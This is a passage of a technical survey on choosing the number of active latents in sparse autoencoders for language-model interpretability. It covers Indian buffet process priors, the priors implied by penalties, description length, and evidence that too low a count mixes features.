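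Doshi-Velez and Williamson (2015), in *Restricted Indian Buffet Processes*, trace the problem to how the prior is constructed. Each column is an independent event, and the number of independent rare events that occur follows a Poisson distribution whatever the frequencies of the individual features. They give cases where this is wrong, such as a clinic that sees far more patients with no serious illness than a Poisson distribution allows, or an audio recording whose exact number of speakers is known.

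The restricted Indian buffet process (IBP) lets the researcher choose any distribution over the number of active features per item. It draws a count J from that distribution, then draws a set of features conditional on the set having exactly J members. If every item must have the same J, one can run the ordinary IBP, in which customers represent items and dishes represent features, and discard every customer who takes a different number of dishes. The discarded customers' choices must still count towards the dishes' popularity, because otherwise the result would depend on the order of the customers.

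This answers the objection but weakens the second view, because the researcher has to supply the distribution of counts. If that distribution allows only one value, the researcher is choosing k again, as in TopK, and the prior only helps decide *which* features are active. Fixing the count at J also makes it impossible to determine the features' frequencies from any amount of data, because doubling every feature's odds of being present leaves the relative probabilities of all sets of J features unchanged.

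### A total that never stops growing

In every version so far, the number of features keeps growing as data is added. Ohn (2022) argues in *The convergent Indian buffet process* that this growth produces unnecessary features when the true number is finite, as when a few economic forces drive the returns of many stocks. In the convergent version, the total number of features follows a Poisson distribution with mean γ, and each feature's frequency comes from a fixed beta distribution. New features become rare so quickly that the number in use levels off at this total.

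Ohn simulated data with four true factors and between 50 and 300 objects, repeating each case 100 times. The two-parameter IBP overestimated the number of factors, and the error grew with the number of objects. The convergent version was accurate at every size. The comparison was somewhat uneven because, based on the paper's formulas and settings, the expected number of features under the IBP prior was about 18 with 50 objects and 34 with 300, but about one under the convergent prior. Some of the gap may come from those starting points rather than from unlimited growth.

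A trained network is finite, so it seems natural to assume that its total number of features levels off. This assumption matters more when it replaces the power-law example, which adds 46,700 features over the second million tokens, than when it replaces the one-parameter IBP, which adds only 35.

### Independent features and near-duplicates

The IBP treats features as independent given their frequencies. On a token like "Canada", the presence of "North America" does not raise the probability of "country". Griffiths and Ghahramani mention an extension that adds a second process to capture which features occur together. They also describe an extension for sequences, in which each row of the table depends on the row before. This would suit text better than exchangeability, because neighbouring tokens are often about the same subject. According to Doshi-Velez and Williamson, IBP variants with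 correlated features still have Poisson counts.

The beta process also has no mechanism for detecting redundant features, as Bhattacharya and Bhattacharya (2026) point out in *Bayesian Nonparametric Factor Analysis via Marginalized Dirichlet Process Column Clustering*, and this directly affects the count. Suppose the posterior contains two nearly identical directions for one concept. If both are active whenever the concept is present, the active count is one too high on each of those inputs. If only one is active at a time, the active count is right but the total number of features is too high.

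The proposed alternative is a prior that allows two columns of directions to be exactly equal and so merge into one. In simulations with 5 and 10 true factors, it recovered both numbers exactly, while an established method that shrinks later factors towards zero found 13 and 22. The new prior only partly solves the problem here, because it needs a fixed upper limit on the number of candidate factors and gives every sample a value on every factor. It therefore estimates something like dictionary size, not the number of factors active on one input.

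### Choosing α

The most awkward objection to the second view is that α is the mean active count under the prior. Setting α to 50 is therefore much like setting a BatchTopK target of 50, except that the data can move the count away from 50.

The usual reply is to give α its own prior and infer it. Griffiths and Ghahramani did this for the photographs. *An Infinite BART Model* (Battiston and Luo, 2025) uses the three-parameter IBP to decide which of an unlimited number of decision trees contribute to each prediction. It puts priors on all three parameters because the shape of the table is sensitive to them.

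In the one-parameter version, the inferred α depends on the number of features in use and not on how many each item has, because α appears in the formula for the probability of a table only in α^(K₊) · e^(−αH_N). *Posterior Contraction Rate of Sparse Latent Feature Models with Application to Proteomics* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) gives α a Gamma(1, 1) prior, which has a mean of 1. The posterior mean of α for a given table is then (K₊ + 1)/(H_N + 1). For a table with a million tokens and 32,768 features, this is about 2,130, even if every token has exactly 50 features. With that α, the prior mean for the next token is over two thousand features. Inferring β as well removes this conflict, so anyone who wants to infer the count from the data needs at least the two-parameter version.

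### Whether the posterior finds the true number

If the data come from a definite number of features, the posterior should ideally settle on that number as data accumulate. Statisticians call a method with this property *consistent*, and a close relative of the IBP lacks it.

A related model, the *Dirichlet process mixture*, assigns each item to exactly one cluster and allows an unlimited number of clusters. In *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, Miller and Harrison (2013) analysed what may be the easiest possible case, in which the data come from a single bell curve and the model's clusters have exactly the right shape and width. As the data grow, the posterior probability of one cluster goes to zero. In a companion paper, *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (2013), they proved that the posterior fails to concentrate on the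 true number of clusters for a wide class of such priors and nearly all the usual cluster shapes. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) generalises their result.

Roughly, the prior always leaves some probability for new clusters, however much data has arrived, and adding a small cluster that almost coincides with a real one barely worsens the fit. The number of clusters these models infer is therefore unreliable, even though they can still estimate the overall distribution of the data well.

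The proofs about clusters don't automatically apply to features, but Ohn's simulation suggests that the IBP may have a similar weakness. Bhattacharya and Bhattacharya proved that, under their own prior and with a fixed limit on the number of candidates, the posterior does not underestimate the number of factors in the long run. It is still a conjecture that the posterior does not overestimate the number either.

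Li and colleagues proved a more encouraging result about the IBP itself. They considered the matrix that lists how many features each pair of items shares. The posterior for this matrix converges to the truth if each feature belongs to only a small fraction of the items and there are enough measurements of each item. An item shares all its features with itself, so the diagonal of the matrix contains the active counts. These are whole numbers, so once the error is below one, the IBP recovers exactly how many features each item has.

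Inference with such a prior need not recover the total number of features. Three items could have three features, each shared by a different pair, or four features, one shared by all three items and one private to each. In both cases, every item has two features and every pair has one in common. In the model that Li and colleagues use, the probability of the data depends on the feature table only through the matrix of shared features, so only the prior, not the data, can distinguish three features from four. In this setting, the data therefore constrain the number of active features per item better than the dictionary size.

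The conditions are hard to meet for a language model. The number of measurements per item has to grow faster than p(log p)², where p is the number of items. For activations, the items would be tokens and the measurements the few thousand numbers in each activation vector. The theorem therefore covers cases with many more dimensions than tokens, but researchers usually train dictionaries on millions of tokens or more. It also assumes that the IBP's model of the data is correct, including that each feature is either fully present or absent and that the size of the noise is known.

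## What sparsity penalties already assume, and autoencoders with explicit priors

In the first view, the count depends on a penalty the researcher chooses, and in the second it depends on a prior and the data. The two are closely related, because minimising reconstruction error plus a penalty amounts to finding the most probable explanation under some prior. Anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder has therefore already adopted a prior, usually without writing it down.

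### The prior behind each penalty

Suppose that an activation x is the dictionary's reconstruction x̂ plus random noise with variance σ² in each coordinate. Call the full list of latent values on an input its *code*, a. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a code is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of x given that code. Taking the negative logarithm, multiplying by 2σ² and dropping constants gives

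‖x − x̂‖² − 2σ² log P(a)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second corresponds to the penalty. A code that minimises error plus a penalty R(a) is therefore the most probable code under a prior proportional to e^(−R(a)/2σ²).

Olshausen and Field made this argument in the 1990s for sparse coding, the forerunner of SAEs. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) works out the prior that each common type of SAE implies. The last column of the table gives the active counts for codes drawn from that prior.

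| Method | Penalty or constraint | Matching prior | Active count under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | λ times the sum of the values | Independent Laplace distributions | Every latent is active |
| JumpReLU | λ times the number of active latents | Independent on-off switches | Close to Poisson |
| TopK | Exactly K active latents | All sets of K latents equally likely | Always K |
| BatchTopK | K active latents on average | All sets of the same size equally likely | Varies, with mean K |

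The Laplace distribution in the first row has a sharp peak at zero but gives zero itself no probability, so a code drawn from it has every latent at least slightly active. The zeros in an L1 dictionary appear only because training looks for the single most probable code, which can have latents exactly at the peak. This prior also explains shrinkage, because its density falls steadily as a latent's value rises, so the most probable value is always a little below the one that fits best.

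In the JumpReLU row, each of the m latents is on with probability π, independently of the others. A particular set of L active latents then has probability π^L(1 − π)^(m−L), and the number of active latents is close to Poisson, as it is under the IBP. The objection to the IBP, that real counts vary far more than a Poisson distribution allows, therefore also applies to JumpReLU's implied prior.

All four priors treat a text's tokens as independent draws from one distribution, so the expected number of concepts is the same for the first token and the thousandth. Lubana and colleagues argue that this conflicts with their measurements, in which activations need more dimensions as a text goes on.

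The match between penalties and priors applies only to the single most probable code for a given dictionary, not the full posterior, and an SAE's encoder only approximates that code.

### The price of switching on a latent

The on-off prior turns an expected count into a penalty. Switching on one more latent multiplies the prior probability of the code by π/(1 − π). Leaving aside how strong the latent is, this adds

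λ = 2σ² log((1 − π)/π)

to the loss. For a dictionary of 32,768 latents with 50 active on average, π is 0.0015, the odds against any one latent are 654 to 1, and the price is about 13σ². If the directions are at right angles, a latent's score must then be at least 3.6 times the noise's standard deviation to be worth switching on.

The expected count has little effect on this penalty. Expecting 100 active latents lowers it to 11.6σ², and expecting 25 raises it to 14.4σ². The noise variance matters far more, since doubling σ² doubles the penalty. A researcher who doubles λ could be assuming twice the noise variance with the same expected count. If the noise variance stayed the same, the odds against each latent being active would have to rise from 654 to 1 to about 428,000 to 1, and the expected count would fall from 50 to 0.08.

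This is why you can't tell from λ what count to expect. In an SAE, σ² stands for everything the dictionary leaves out, including features without a latent, and researchers don't usually estimate it separately.

It takes more evidence to call a latent active when the prior allows a wider range of strengths. If an active latent is equally likely to have any strength from 0 to κ, where κ is much larger than σ, then comparing "on, at some unknown strength" with "off" adds roughly 2σ² log(0.4κ/σ) to the penalty for each active latent. For κ = 100σ, the total penalty rises from 13σ² to about 20σ².

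JumpReLU's penalty uses one λ for all latents, as if all were equally common, whereas the IBP learns a frequency for each feature, so its penalty varies. By the formula, the penalty is 9.2σ² for a feature present on one token in a hundred and 23σ² for a feature present on one in a hundred thousand.

### When the noise becomes very small

*MAD-Bayes* (Broderick, Kulis and Jordan, 2012) turns the IBP into an ordinary training objective by taking the posterior for the IBP with a linear model of the data and letting the noise variance shrink towards zero. The method follows a known derivation of K-means, the standard clustering algorithm, from a Bayesian clustering model.

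With α fixed, this limit removes the prior entirely. Each term of the negative log prior is multiplied by 2σ² and vanishes, leaving only the reconstruction error, which the model can reduce to nothing by giving each item its own feature. To keep a penalty, Broderick and colleagues let α shrink together with the noise:

α = e^(−λ²/2σ²)

The probability of a feature table contains the factor α^(K₊), where K₊ is the number of features in use anywhere in the data. After taking the negative logarithm and multiplying by 2σ², this factor becomes λ²K₊. Everything else in the prior still vanishes, so the objective is

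total squared error + λ²K₊

In this limit, the IBP penalises the number of features in the dictionary but not the number active for each item. Once a feature exists, any number of items can use it without further penalty. The usual sparsity penalty, as in a JumpReLU dictionary, instead applies to each use of a latent, while the number of latents is fixed.

In this limit, α also no longer represents the expected number of features per item. If λ² is 1 and σ² is 0.05, α is about 0.00005, and a prior with that mean would give almost every item no features.

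Broderick and colleagues tested algorithms for this objective on the 100 photographs of tabletop objects that Griffiths and Ghahramani had used. The simplest, BP-means, goes through the items one at a time. For each item, it switches each existing feature on or off, whichever gives the smaller error, and creates a new feature if that lowers the error by more than λ². It then recomputes all the features by least squares and repeats. One run took 0.36 seconds, compared with 8,500 seconds for the Gibbs sampler, and 1,000 runs from different starting points took six minutes.

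We would expect five features, one for the bare table and one for each of the four objects. BP-means found six, two related algorithms found five, and the Gibbs sampler found ten. The researchers still had to choose λ², which they set to 1 for this data and 5 for a set of faces. They said they only wanted to show that reasonable values existed.

The objective does not fix how many features are active on an input, as the earlier choice between marking an object's presence and marking its absence shows. One solution starts from the bare table and adds objects, while another starts from the full table and paints over them. Both use five features, so the objective does not favor either, but a photograph of the empty table has one active feature under the first solution and five under the second.

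An objective can penalise both numbers. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (Zhao, Tang and Li, 2026) combines an L1 penalty on every latent value with a second penalty on each latent's largest value across the data set. The second penalty is high for a latent that is strong on even one input, but using that latent on more inputs at the same strength doesn't increase it. Zhao and colleagues derive this objective from a prior and estimate its settings from the data after a short warm-up. On small patches of photographs, they estimated an L1 weight of 1.31, close to the 1.33 that a full search found to be best.

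Their method used 19 of 128 latents across the data, while a JumpReLU dictionary used 61 and had a slightly higher error. Here a prior determined a setting that researchers normally tune. But the reduction they report is in dictionary size, and they don't give the number of latents active per patch.

### Counting in bits

If a sender and receiver agree on the probabilities in advance, the most efficient message for an event of probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. The negative log prior is therefore the number of bits needed to state a code, and the error term, divided by 2σ², corresponds to the bits needed to correct the reconstruction, so the most probable code gives the shortest complete message.

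Measured this way, the priors behind JumpReLU and TopK are almost the same for a typical input. With 50 of 32,768 latents active, stating which ones are active takes about 540 bits under the on-off prior and 536 under the TopK prior, where the receiver already knows the count. The priors differ sharply only on inputs with an unusual number of active latents. With 100 active, the on-off prior needs about 1,008 bits, while the TopK prior with K = 50 has no message for that many.

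Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing a dictionary by the length of this message, its *description length*. They also require that a person can understand each latent separately and then add the explanations together, since a general compression program would produce a short message that nobody could interpret.

Their method has five steps:

1. Fix the largest acceptable error.
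2. Train SAEs of different dictionary sizes and active counts that all stay within that error.
3. Round the latent values as coarsely as the error limit allows.
4. Measure how often each latent takes each rounded value, and compute the average number of bits per input from those frequencies.
5. Keep the SAE with the fewest bits.

An upper bound on the number of bits is L(B + log₂ D), where L is the active count, B is the precision of each value in bits and D is the dictionary size. For a public GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active on average, and 7 bits per value, the bound is 1,405 bits per token. Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. This comparison overstates the SAE's advantage because the SAE reproduces only 93 percent of the variance, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge.

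At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens and always use just one. The paper puts the description length at 13,993 bits, but its formula gives about 2,006. The calculation seems to multiply by the 7 bits of precision instead of adding them. Either figure is higher than the ordinary dictionary's, even though the active count is as low as possible. Minimising description length therefore rules out this useless solution, which minimising the active count alone would favour.

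Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the full method on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The latents were small fragments of digits when many were active and the dictionary was small. They looked like whole digits copied from the data when few were active and the dictionary was large. The description was shortest between these extremes, where the latents resembled pen strokes that could be part of several different digits.

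The dictionary that gives the shortest description is not always the one that uses the fewest latents per input. Suppose two features, A and B, are each present on 10 percent of inputs. A dictionary can have one latent for each feature, or three latents for "A only", "B only" and "both". Ayonrinde and colleagues analyse this choice in general, and the table compares the two dictionaries in two cases.

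| Inputs with both features | Latents | Mean active count | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | Two | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 1 percent | Three | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| 8 percent | Two | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 8 percent | Three | 0.12 | 0.69 |

The three-latent version always has the lower count, so a sparsity penalty favours it even when A and B are unrelated. Description length favours it only when the two features often occur together.

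In other cases the shorter description has the higher count. Suppose half of all inputs show an animal and half of those show a bird. Separate latents for "bird" and "other animal" give a mean count of 0.5 and take 1.62 bits. If the latents are instead "animal" and "bird", and the sender mentions "bird" only when "animal" is on, the mean count rises to 0.75 but the description takes only 1.50 bits.

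Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that the method cannot choose an active count for a given dictionary size, because it compares only SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error. At a fixed size, the error generally falls as the active count rises, so choosing an error limit in effect restricts the count to a narrow range.

Adding the bits for the remaining error to the message would avoid the limit only if we knew σ², which we need to convert squared error into bits. The same unknown quantity appears in the penalty for using a latent. We can use description length to choose between a large, sparse dictionary and a smaller, denser one of equal accuracy, but not to decide how accurate the description should be.

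### A penalty on entropy

Training many SAEs for such a comparison takes a lot of compute, and Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest putting the number of bits directly into the training loss. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does something close to this. Its latents are either 0 or 1, so the average number of bits, or *entropy*, is easy to estimate from how often each latent is on in a batch. The loss adds this entropy to the reconstruction error. It also penalises latents that tend to switch on together, because adding up their separate entropies overstates the total when they are related.

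In a test on synthetic data, each vector was the sum of a random selection from r directions, so the true entropy was r bits. The autoencoder's estimate came close to r for dictionaries of several sizes. Without the entropy and correlation penalties, the estimate was clearly too high.

Cho and colleagues then trained separate autoencoders for different layers and token positions of Llama 3.2-1B, using 262,144 text samples. Entropy rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off. In deeper layers, it levelled off later and at a higher value. In a sentiment task, however, giving the model more worked examples made the prompt longer but lowered the entropy at the final token.

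These figures describe how much a collection of activations varies, not how many latents are active on one input. A latent that is always on adds one to the active count for every input but nothing to the entropy, because its value never changes. Restricting latents to 0 and 1 also brings back the IBP's assumption that a feature is either fully present or absent. The dictionary may then need several latents to express one feature's strength, which would raise the count.

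### Autoencoders with an Indian buffet prior

One can also choose a prior explicitly instead of inferring it from a penalty, usually with a *variational autoencoder*. Its encoder produces a probability distribution for each latent instead of a single value. Training draws a value from each distribution, decodes these values, and minimizes the reconstruction error plus a measure of how far the distributions are from the prior. The trained encoder approximates the posterior without running a slow sampler for every input.

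Singh, Ling and Doshi-Velez used an IBP prior in such an autoencoder in *Structured Variational Autoencoders for the Beta-Bernoulli Process*. They limited the model to 100 latents (*truncation*) because a computer cannot store an unlimited number. They set α to 10 and trained the model on handwritten digits. Although they multiplied one of the prior's terms by 10,000 to strengthen it, each digit used about 18 features on average. They concluded that the IBP was not restraining the model enough and that the model used extra features to improve reconstruction.

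Xu, Srivastava and Sutton (2019), in *Variational Russian Roulette for Deep Bayesian Nonparametrics*, found a second reason for high counts. In truncated models, many features were active but had no effect on the output, because the decoder had learned to ignore them. The strengths of these dummy features followed the prior almost exactly, so training could reduce the loss very little by switching them off. We can therefore learn little about the input from a count that includes them.

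Xu and colleagues removed the truncation with a method from statistical physics. Without truncation, the training loss is an infinite sum over every possible number of features. A *Russian roulette* estimator stops the sum at a random point and gives later terms extra weight to make up for how often it omits them. For a sum of two terms, T₁ + T₂, it could return T₁ half the time and T₁ + 2T₂ the other half, which averages to T₁ + T₂. The model learns its size during training by learning the stopping probabilities.

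On handwritten digits, the method used 14 features, while truncated models used all 50 available. On images of clothing, it used 9 instead of 50. In both cases, it fit the data about as well as the better truncated method. The network also ran about 1.35 times faster with 14 features than with 50.

The most informative test used synthetic images made from four patterns, because the true average was known to be 2.3 patterns per image. Xu and colleagues estimated 3.5 with their method, and 5.6 and 6.0 with two truncated methods. All three methods approximated the same posterior, using the same prior and data, so the inferred count depended heavily on the approximation method. Even the closest estimate was about 50 percent too high.

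### Adding noise to a sparse autoencoder

These tests all used images or synthetic data. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (Baker and Li, 2025) tested a different prior on activations from a small one-layer language model. The encoder gives each of 2,048 latents a mean and a variance, draws a random value for each from the resulting distribution, and keeps the 256 largest. The prior for each latent is a standard normal distribution.

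Existing software for this method fixed the variance at 1 and skipped the random draw. The prior term is then half the sum of the squared means, so the method is a TopK autoencoder with a penalty on squared values. The two programs still gave different results until Baker and Li matched five implementation details, such as the initial lengths of the directions, after which they found no measurable difference.

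With the random draw switched on, the share of variance explained fell from 90 to 33 percent, even at the best setting tried. Removing the prior's term from the loss raised the share only to 35 percent, so the prior was not the main cause. The drop came from the noise, which was 80 to 540 times larger than the typical gap between the lowest-ranked latent selected and the highest-ranked one left out. Two passes over the same token selected sets that shared only 11 percent of their combined latents, compared with about 7 percent for two random sets of that size.

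The active count was 256 on every pass, although most of the selected latents changed. A stable count is therefore not evidence that the latents are meaningful. When Baker and Li replaced TopK with JumpReLU, which lets the count vary, the noise moved the count away from its target.

The experiment is weak evidence for or against the second view, because a bell curve, like a Laplace distribution, gives no probability to an exact zero. The bell curve is a prior on strengths, and TopK still sets the count. Other combinations may work better. Baker and Li mention VAEase, a 2025 hybrid whose developers report sparser codes than either ordinary or variational autoencoders produce.

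### What an IBP dictionary would cost at scale

A fair test of the second view would be to train an IBP dictionary on a large language model's activations and compare its counts with those of an ordinary SAE. None of the IBP experiments described here did this. The closest comparison is on image patches, where Zhao and colleagues report a root-mean-square error of 0.119 for an IBP dictionary and 0.104 for a JumpReLU autoencoder. They also applied their own method to the image tokens of a model that answers questions about pictures, but that method does not use an IBP prior.

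These papers don't estimate running time at language-model scale either, but their results allow a rough guess. The Gibbs sampler took 8,500 seconds to make about 1,000 passes over a table of 100 photographs and ten features, or about 8.5 milliseconds per cell. At that speed, one pass over a table of a million tokens and 32,768 features would take almost nine years. A modern implementation could be a thousand times faster but would still need about three days per pass, and probably many passes.

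A variational autoencoder should need much less compute. Its encoder has to compute a score for every latent, as an SAE's does, so a truncated IBP version with a linear decoder might take about as much compute to train as an L1 dictionary of the same size. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on 500 million tokens each, which suggests that a lack of compute alone would not prevent the experiment.

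Removing the truncation would be harder, because the Russian roulette estimator requires the loss at every dictionary size up to the point where it stops. That takes modest compute for 14 features, but a dictionary of 32,768 could require tens of thousands of related losses at each training step, unless they can share most of the computation.

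## Third view: each model has a correct average count to be recovered

On the third view, the correct average count is a fact about the model that researchers have to discover. If a model represents about 200 features on a typical token, then many of the latents in a dictionary that uses only 50 per token will point in the wrong directions, so the dictionary is not just a coarser description of the same features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue for this in *Sparse but Wrong* (ICML 2026), and most of the evidence for the view comes from them and their collaborators.

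### Toy models with a known count

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso began with artificial activations, for which they knew the true count. Their smallest model has five features at right angles to one another. Each is present on 40 percent of inputs, so the true mean count is 2. One of the five, the shared feature, tends to occur with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated.

A BatchTopK dictionary trained at a mean count of 2 recovered all five features. The researchers then started a second dictionary at the correct solution and trained it at a mean of 1.8, which is possible because BatchTopK fixes only the average count. Training moved it away from that solution. The latents for the other four features each took on a component of the shared feature, but no component of each other's features.

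If the shared feature tended to be absent when the others were present, the four latents took on a *negative* component of it. If the shared feature was uncorrelated with the others, the latents didn't mix them. Mixing also grew as the count fell, and below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the features. Negative correlations are common in language, so a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative amount of "Harry Potter".

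The larger toy model has 50 features with random correlations, and an average of 11 are active per input. A dictionary trained at a count of 11 recovered the features exactly. At 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and the latents for common features were the worst affected. At 18, some latents were mixtures but many were still correct.

The dictionary trained at 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, limited to the same count, had an error of 4.88 because it leaves out six of the eleven features present on an average input. According to *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, a post about the same experiment, feature strengths vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.15. BatchTopK drops the weakest features, whose squared strengths average about 0.8, so leaving out six adds roughly 4.8 to the error. The trained dictionary recovers part of this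 loss by mixing features. Below the true count, the correct dictionary would therefore rank last on a sparsity-reconstruction curve.

### Why squared error rewards mixing

Suppose two features, A and B, are both present at strength 1, and the limit on the count leaves only A's latent active. The correct dictionary reconstructs A and misses B, so its squared error is 1. If A's latent is tilted slightly towards B, to A + 0.1B rescaled to length one, the error on this input falls to 0.80.

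The tilt increases the error on other inputs. When A is present without B, the latent wrongly adds a little B, and the error rises from 0 to 0.01. When both latents are active, it rises to 0.02. But the error falls 20 times as much on an input where B is left out as it rises on an input where B is absent. Halving the tilt roughly halves the fall and quarters the rise, so even if B is very rarely left out, a small enough tilt reduces the average error.

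Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove two theorems about this. Both assume that the encoder and decoder use the same directions and have no bias terms. Theorem F.1 covers two features and two latents, where only one latent can be active at a time. If the features ever occur together, the dictionary with the lowest expected error mixes them. Theorem F.2 extends this to any number of features and a TopK limit of K. If some inputs have more than K features, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error, so training moves away from it even if it starts there.

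The table compares errors in three cases. The 20-feature case comes from *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, an earlier post on the same problem.

| Features | True mean count | Count allowed | Error, correct dictionary | Error, mixed dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 5 | 4 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 11 | 5 | 4.88 | 2.73 |

The theorems and the experiments do not match completely. Theorem F.2 requires only that features sometimes occur together, and its formula always favours a positive component because strengths are positive. In the experiments, however, uncorrelated features did not mix, and negatively correlated features mixed negatively. The paper attributes this to the correlation changing the sign of a term in the formula, but that term is an average of products of positive numbers, so it cannot be negative.

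The bias, which the theorems leave out, is the more likely explanation. A bias can add a missing feature's average strength to every reconstruction. Mixing a positive component of the feature into a latent then helps only if the feature is more common than usual when that latent is active, while a negative component helps if the feature is less common.

The condition in Theorem F.2 is also stricter than a correct average. A TopK dictionary with K equal to the true mean still activates too few latents on every input with more features than average. In the five-feature model, the mean is two, but an input can have up to five features. BatchTopK can activate more latents on inputs with more features, which may be why it recovered the features at the true mean. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect their results to hold for TopK too, but did not test this.

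### Feature hedging

Having too few latents in a dictionary has a similar effect to limiting how many can be active. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied dictionaries with fewer latents than features. If a feature has no latent of its own, mixing part of it into the latents for related features can lower the dictionary's error. They call this *feature hedging*, and *Sparse but Wrong* treats the mixing that occurs at a low count as another form of it.

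Their simplest dictionary has one latent for two features. When the features were independent, the latent matched one of them exactly, and the bias took on the direction of the other at strength 0.2, the probability that the other feature was present. This supports the explanation of why uncorrelated features do not mix.

When the second feature could appear only with the first, the latent mixed the two, with about a quarter as much of the second as of the first. A stronger L1 penalty did not prevent this, because adding the second feature did not make the latent active more often. If the second feature could also appear alone, a strong enough penalty removed the mixing.

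Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in Gemma-2-2b by adding 64 latents to a trained dictionary and training it further. If an old latent contains part of a feature that now has its own latent, that part should move out of the old latent. They measured how far the old latents' directions changed along those of the new latents, beyond what chance would produce. Hedging was much worse in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536.

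Very low counts also increased hedging in BatchTopK dictionaries, but dictionary size had a much larger effect. This may mean that the count matters less than *Sparse but Wrong* implies. However, the measure detects only components that move into new latents, so it could miss mixing caused by a low count alone.

### Starting from the wrong count

Raising a count that started too low did not fully repair the dictionary in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiment on the 50-feature model. They changed the count steadily over 25,000 training steps, then trained for 5,000 more at the true value of 11. A dictionary that started at 20 ended up with the correct features, but one that started at 2 still had many wrong latents.

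Their explanation is that training with too low a count pushes the latents into mixtures, which remain a local minimum after the count is corrected. Too high a count creates no such pressure, because the correct dictionary already reconstructs everything. Theorem F.2 shows that training moves away from the correct solution when the count is too low, but it does not show that training gets stuck at a mixed solution once the count is correct. Training also ran for only 5,000 steps at the correct count, so recovery might just have been slow.

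*L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes a way to avoid choosing a single count. In the 20-feature model, adding the error at a low count to the error at a high count recovered all the features when the two errors were weighted correctly.

The correct count may be easier to find with JumpReLU dictionaries. In the 50-feature model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained them by Anthropic's method with many penalty strengths, and the mean count stayed close to 11 over a wide range of those strengths. If the same happened in language models, researchers could find the right count by looking for the value that hardly changes with the penalty. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed this stability only on artificial data.

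### Measuring overlap between latents

For a language model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cannot compare latents with the true features, so they compare the latents with one another. If many latents contain a bit of the same feature, their directions will be more alike. The measure, *decoder pairwise cosine similarity*, is the average overlap over all pairs:

c_dec = [2/(m(m − 1))] × (sum over all pairs i < j of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|)

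Here m is the number of latents and dᵢ is the direction of latent i. The cosine is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. Three latents with pairwise cosines of 0.2, −0.1 and 0 have a c_dec of 0.1. A third theorem shows why mixing features raises c_dec. If features are at right angles and two latents contain amounts γᵢ and γⱼ of the same extra feature, the cosine between the latents is γᵢγⱼ instead of zero.

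In the 50-feature model, c_dec was lowest at the true count of 11. It was still lowest at roughly that count when the features were compressed into 40 dimensions, which made them overlap.

The product γᵢγⱼ is small when the mixing is mild. In Gemma-2-2b's 2,304-dimensional activation space, two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.017. If every latent contained an extra 0.1 of the same feature, c_dec would rise by only about 10%. c_dec should therefore be better at detecting severe mixing than at locating an exact optimum.

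### Results on Gemma and Llama

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK dictionaries of 32,768 latents at many counts on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1b. They compared c_dec with *sparse probing*, which tests whether a simple classifier can detect a known property of a text, such as its language, from only a few latents (16, for example). The benchmark has more than 100 of these yes-or-no tasks.

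In both models, c_dec rose sharply once the count was too low. The "elbow" just before this rise was at about 200 active latents, where sparse probing also worked best. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, c_dec was lowest near 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU.

Most of the public dictionaries the researchers checked had fewer than 100 active latents, so on this view they are too sparse. The counts in the earlier table of public dictionaries are also all below 200, but those dictionaries are for other models. Too much sparsity could hurt *steering*, in which a researcher turns up a latent to change a model's behaviour. A mixed latent would push several features at once, perhaps in combinations the model never encounters. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this explains some disappointing steering results, but they did not test it.

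The best count is less certain than it may seem from the figure of 200. The theory predicts a minimum in c_dec, and Llama has a clear one. On Gemma's layer 5, the minimum lies somewhere in a wide range of counts where the curve is nearly flat. The researchers use the curve's elbow instead because it coincides with the best probing score, so the two measures agree partly because of that choice. They recommend c_dec mainly for ruling out counts that are clearly wrong, especially low ones.

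Overlap could also arise if a concept varies along a curve, as days of the week might, because many latents could cover neighbouring stretches of it and point in similar directions. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) looked for this in public Gemma-2-2b dictionaries. In some, 10 to 100 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. That is too few to have much effect on an average over the 537 million pairs in a dictionary of 32,768 latents, though weaker similarities among more latents could have a larger effect.

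### One average for thousands of latents

A single average may not suit every latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso projected Gemma's activations onto the latents of dictionaries trained at counts of 10, 200, 750 and 2,000. A latent that mixes many features should have moderately positive or negative projections on unrelated inputs, so a narrow peak around zero suggests little mixing. The peak was wide at counts of 10 and 2,000 and much narrower at 200. It was narrowest at 750, but that dictionary also had a large group of projections with values above 10.

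They suspect that a count of 750 was too low for some latents and too high for others, because BatchTopK's single threshold may not suit them all. JumpReLU, which has a separate threshold for each latent, scored much better on probing at high counts.

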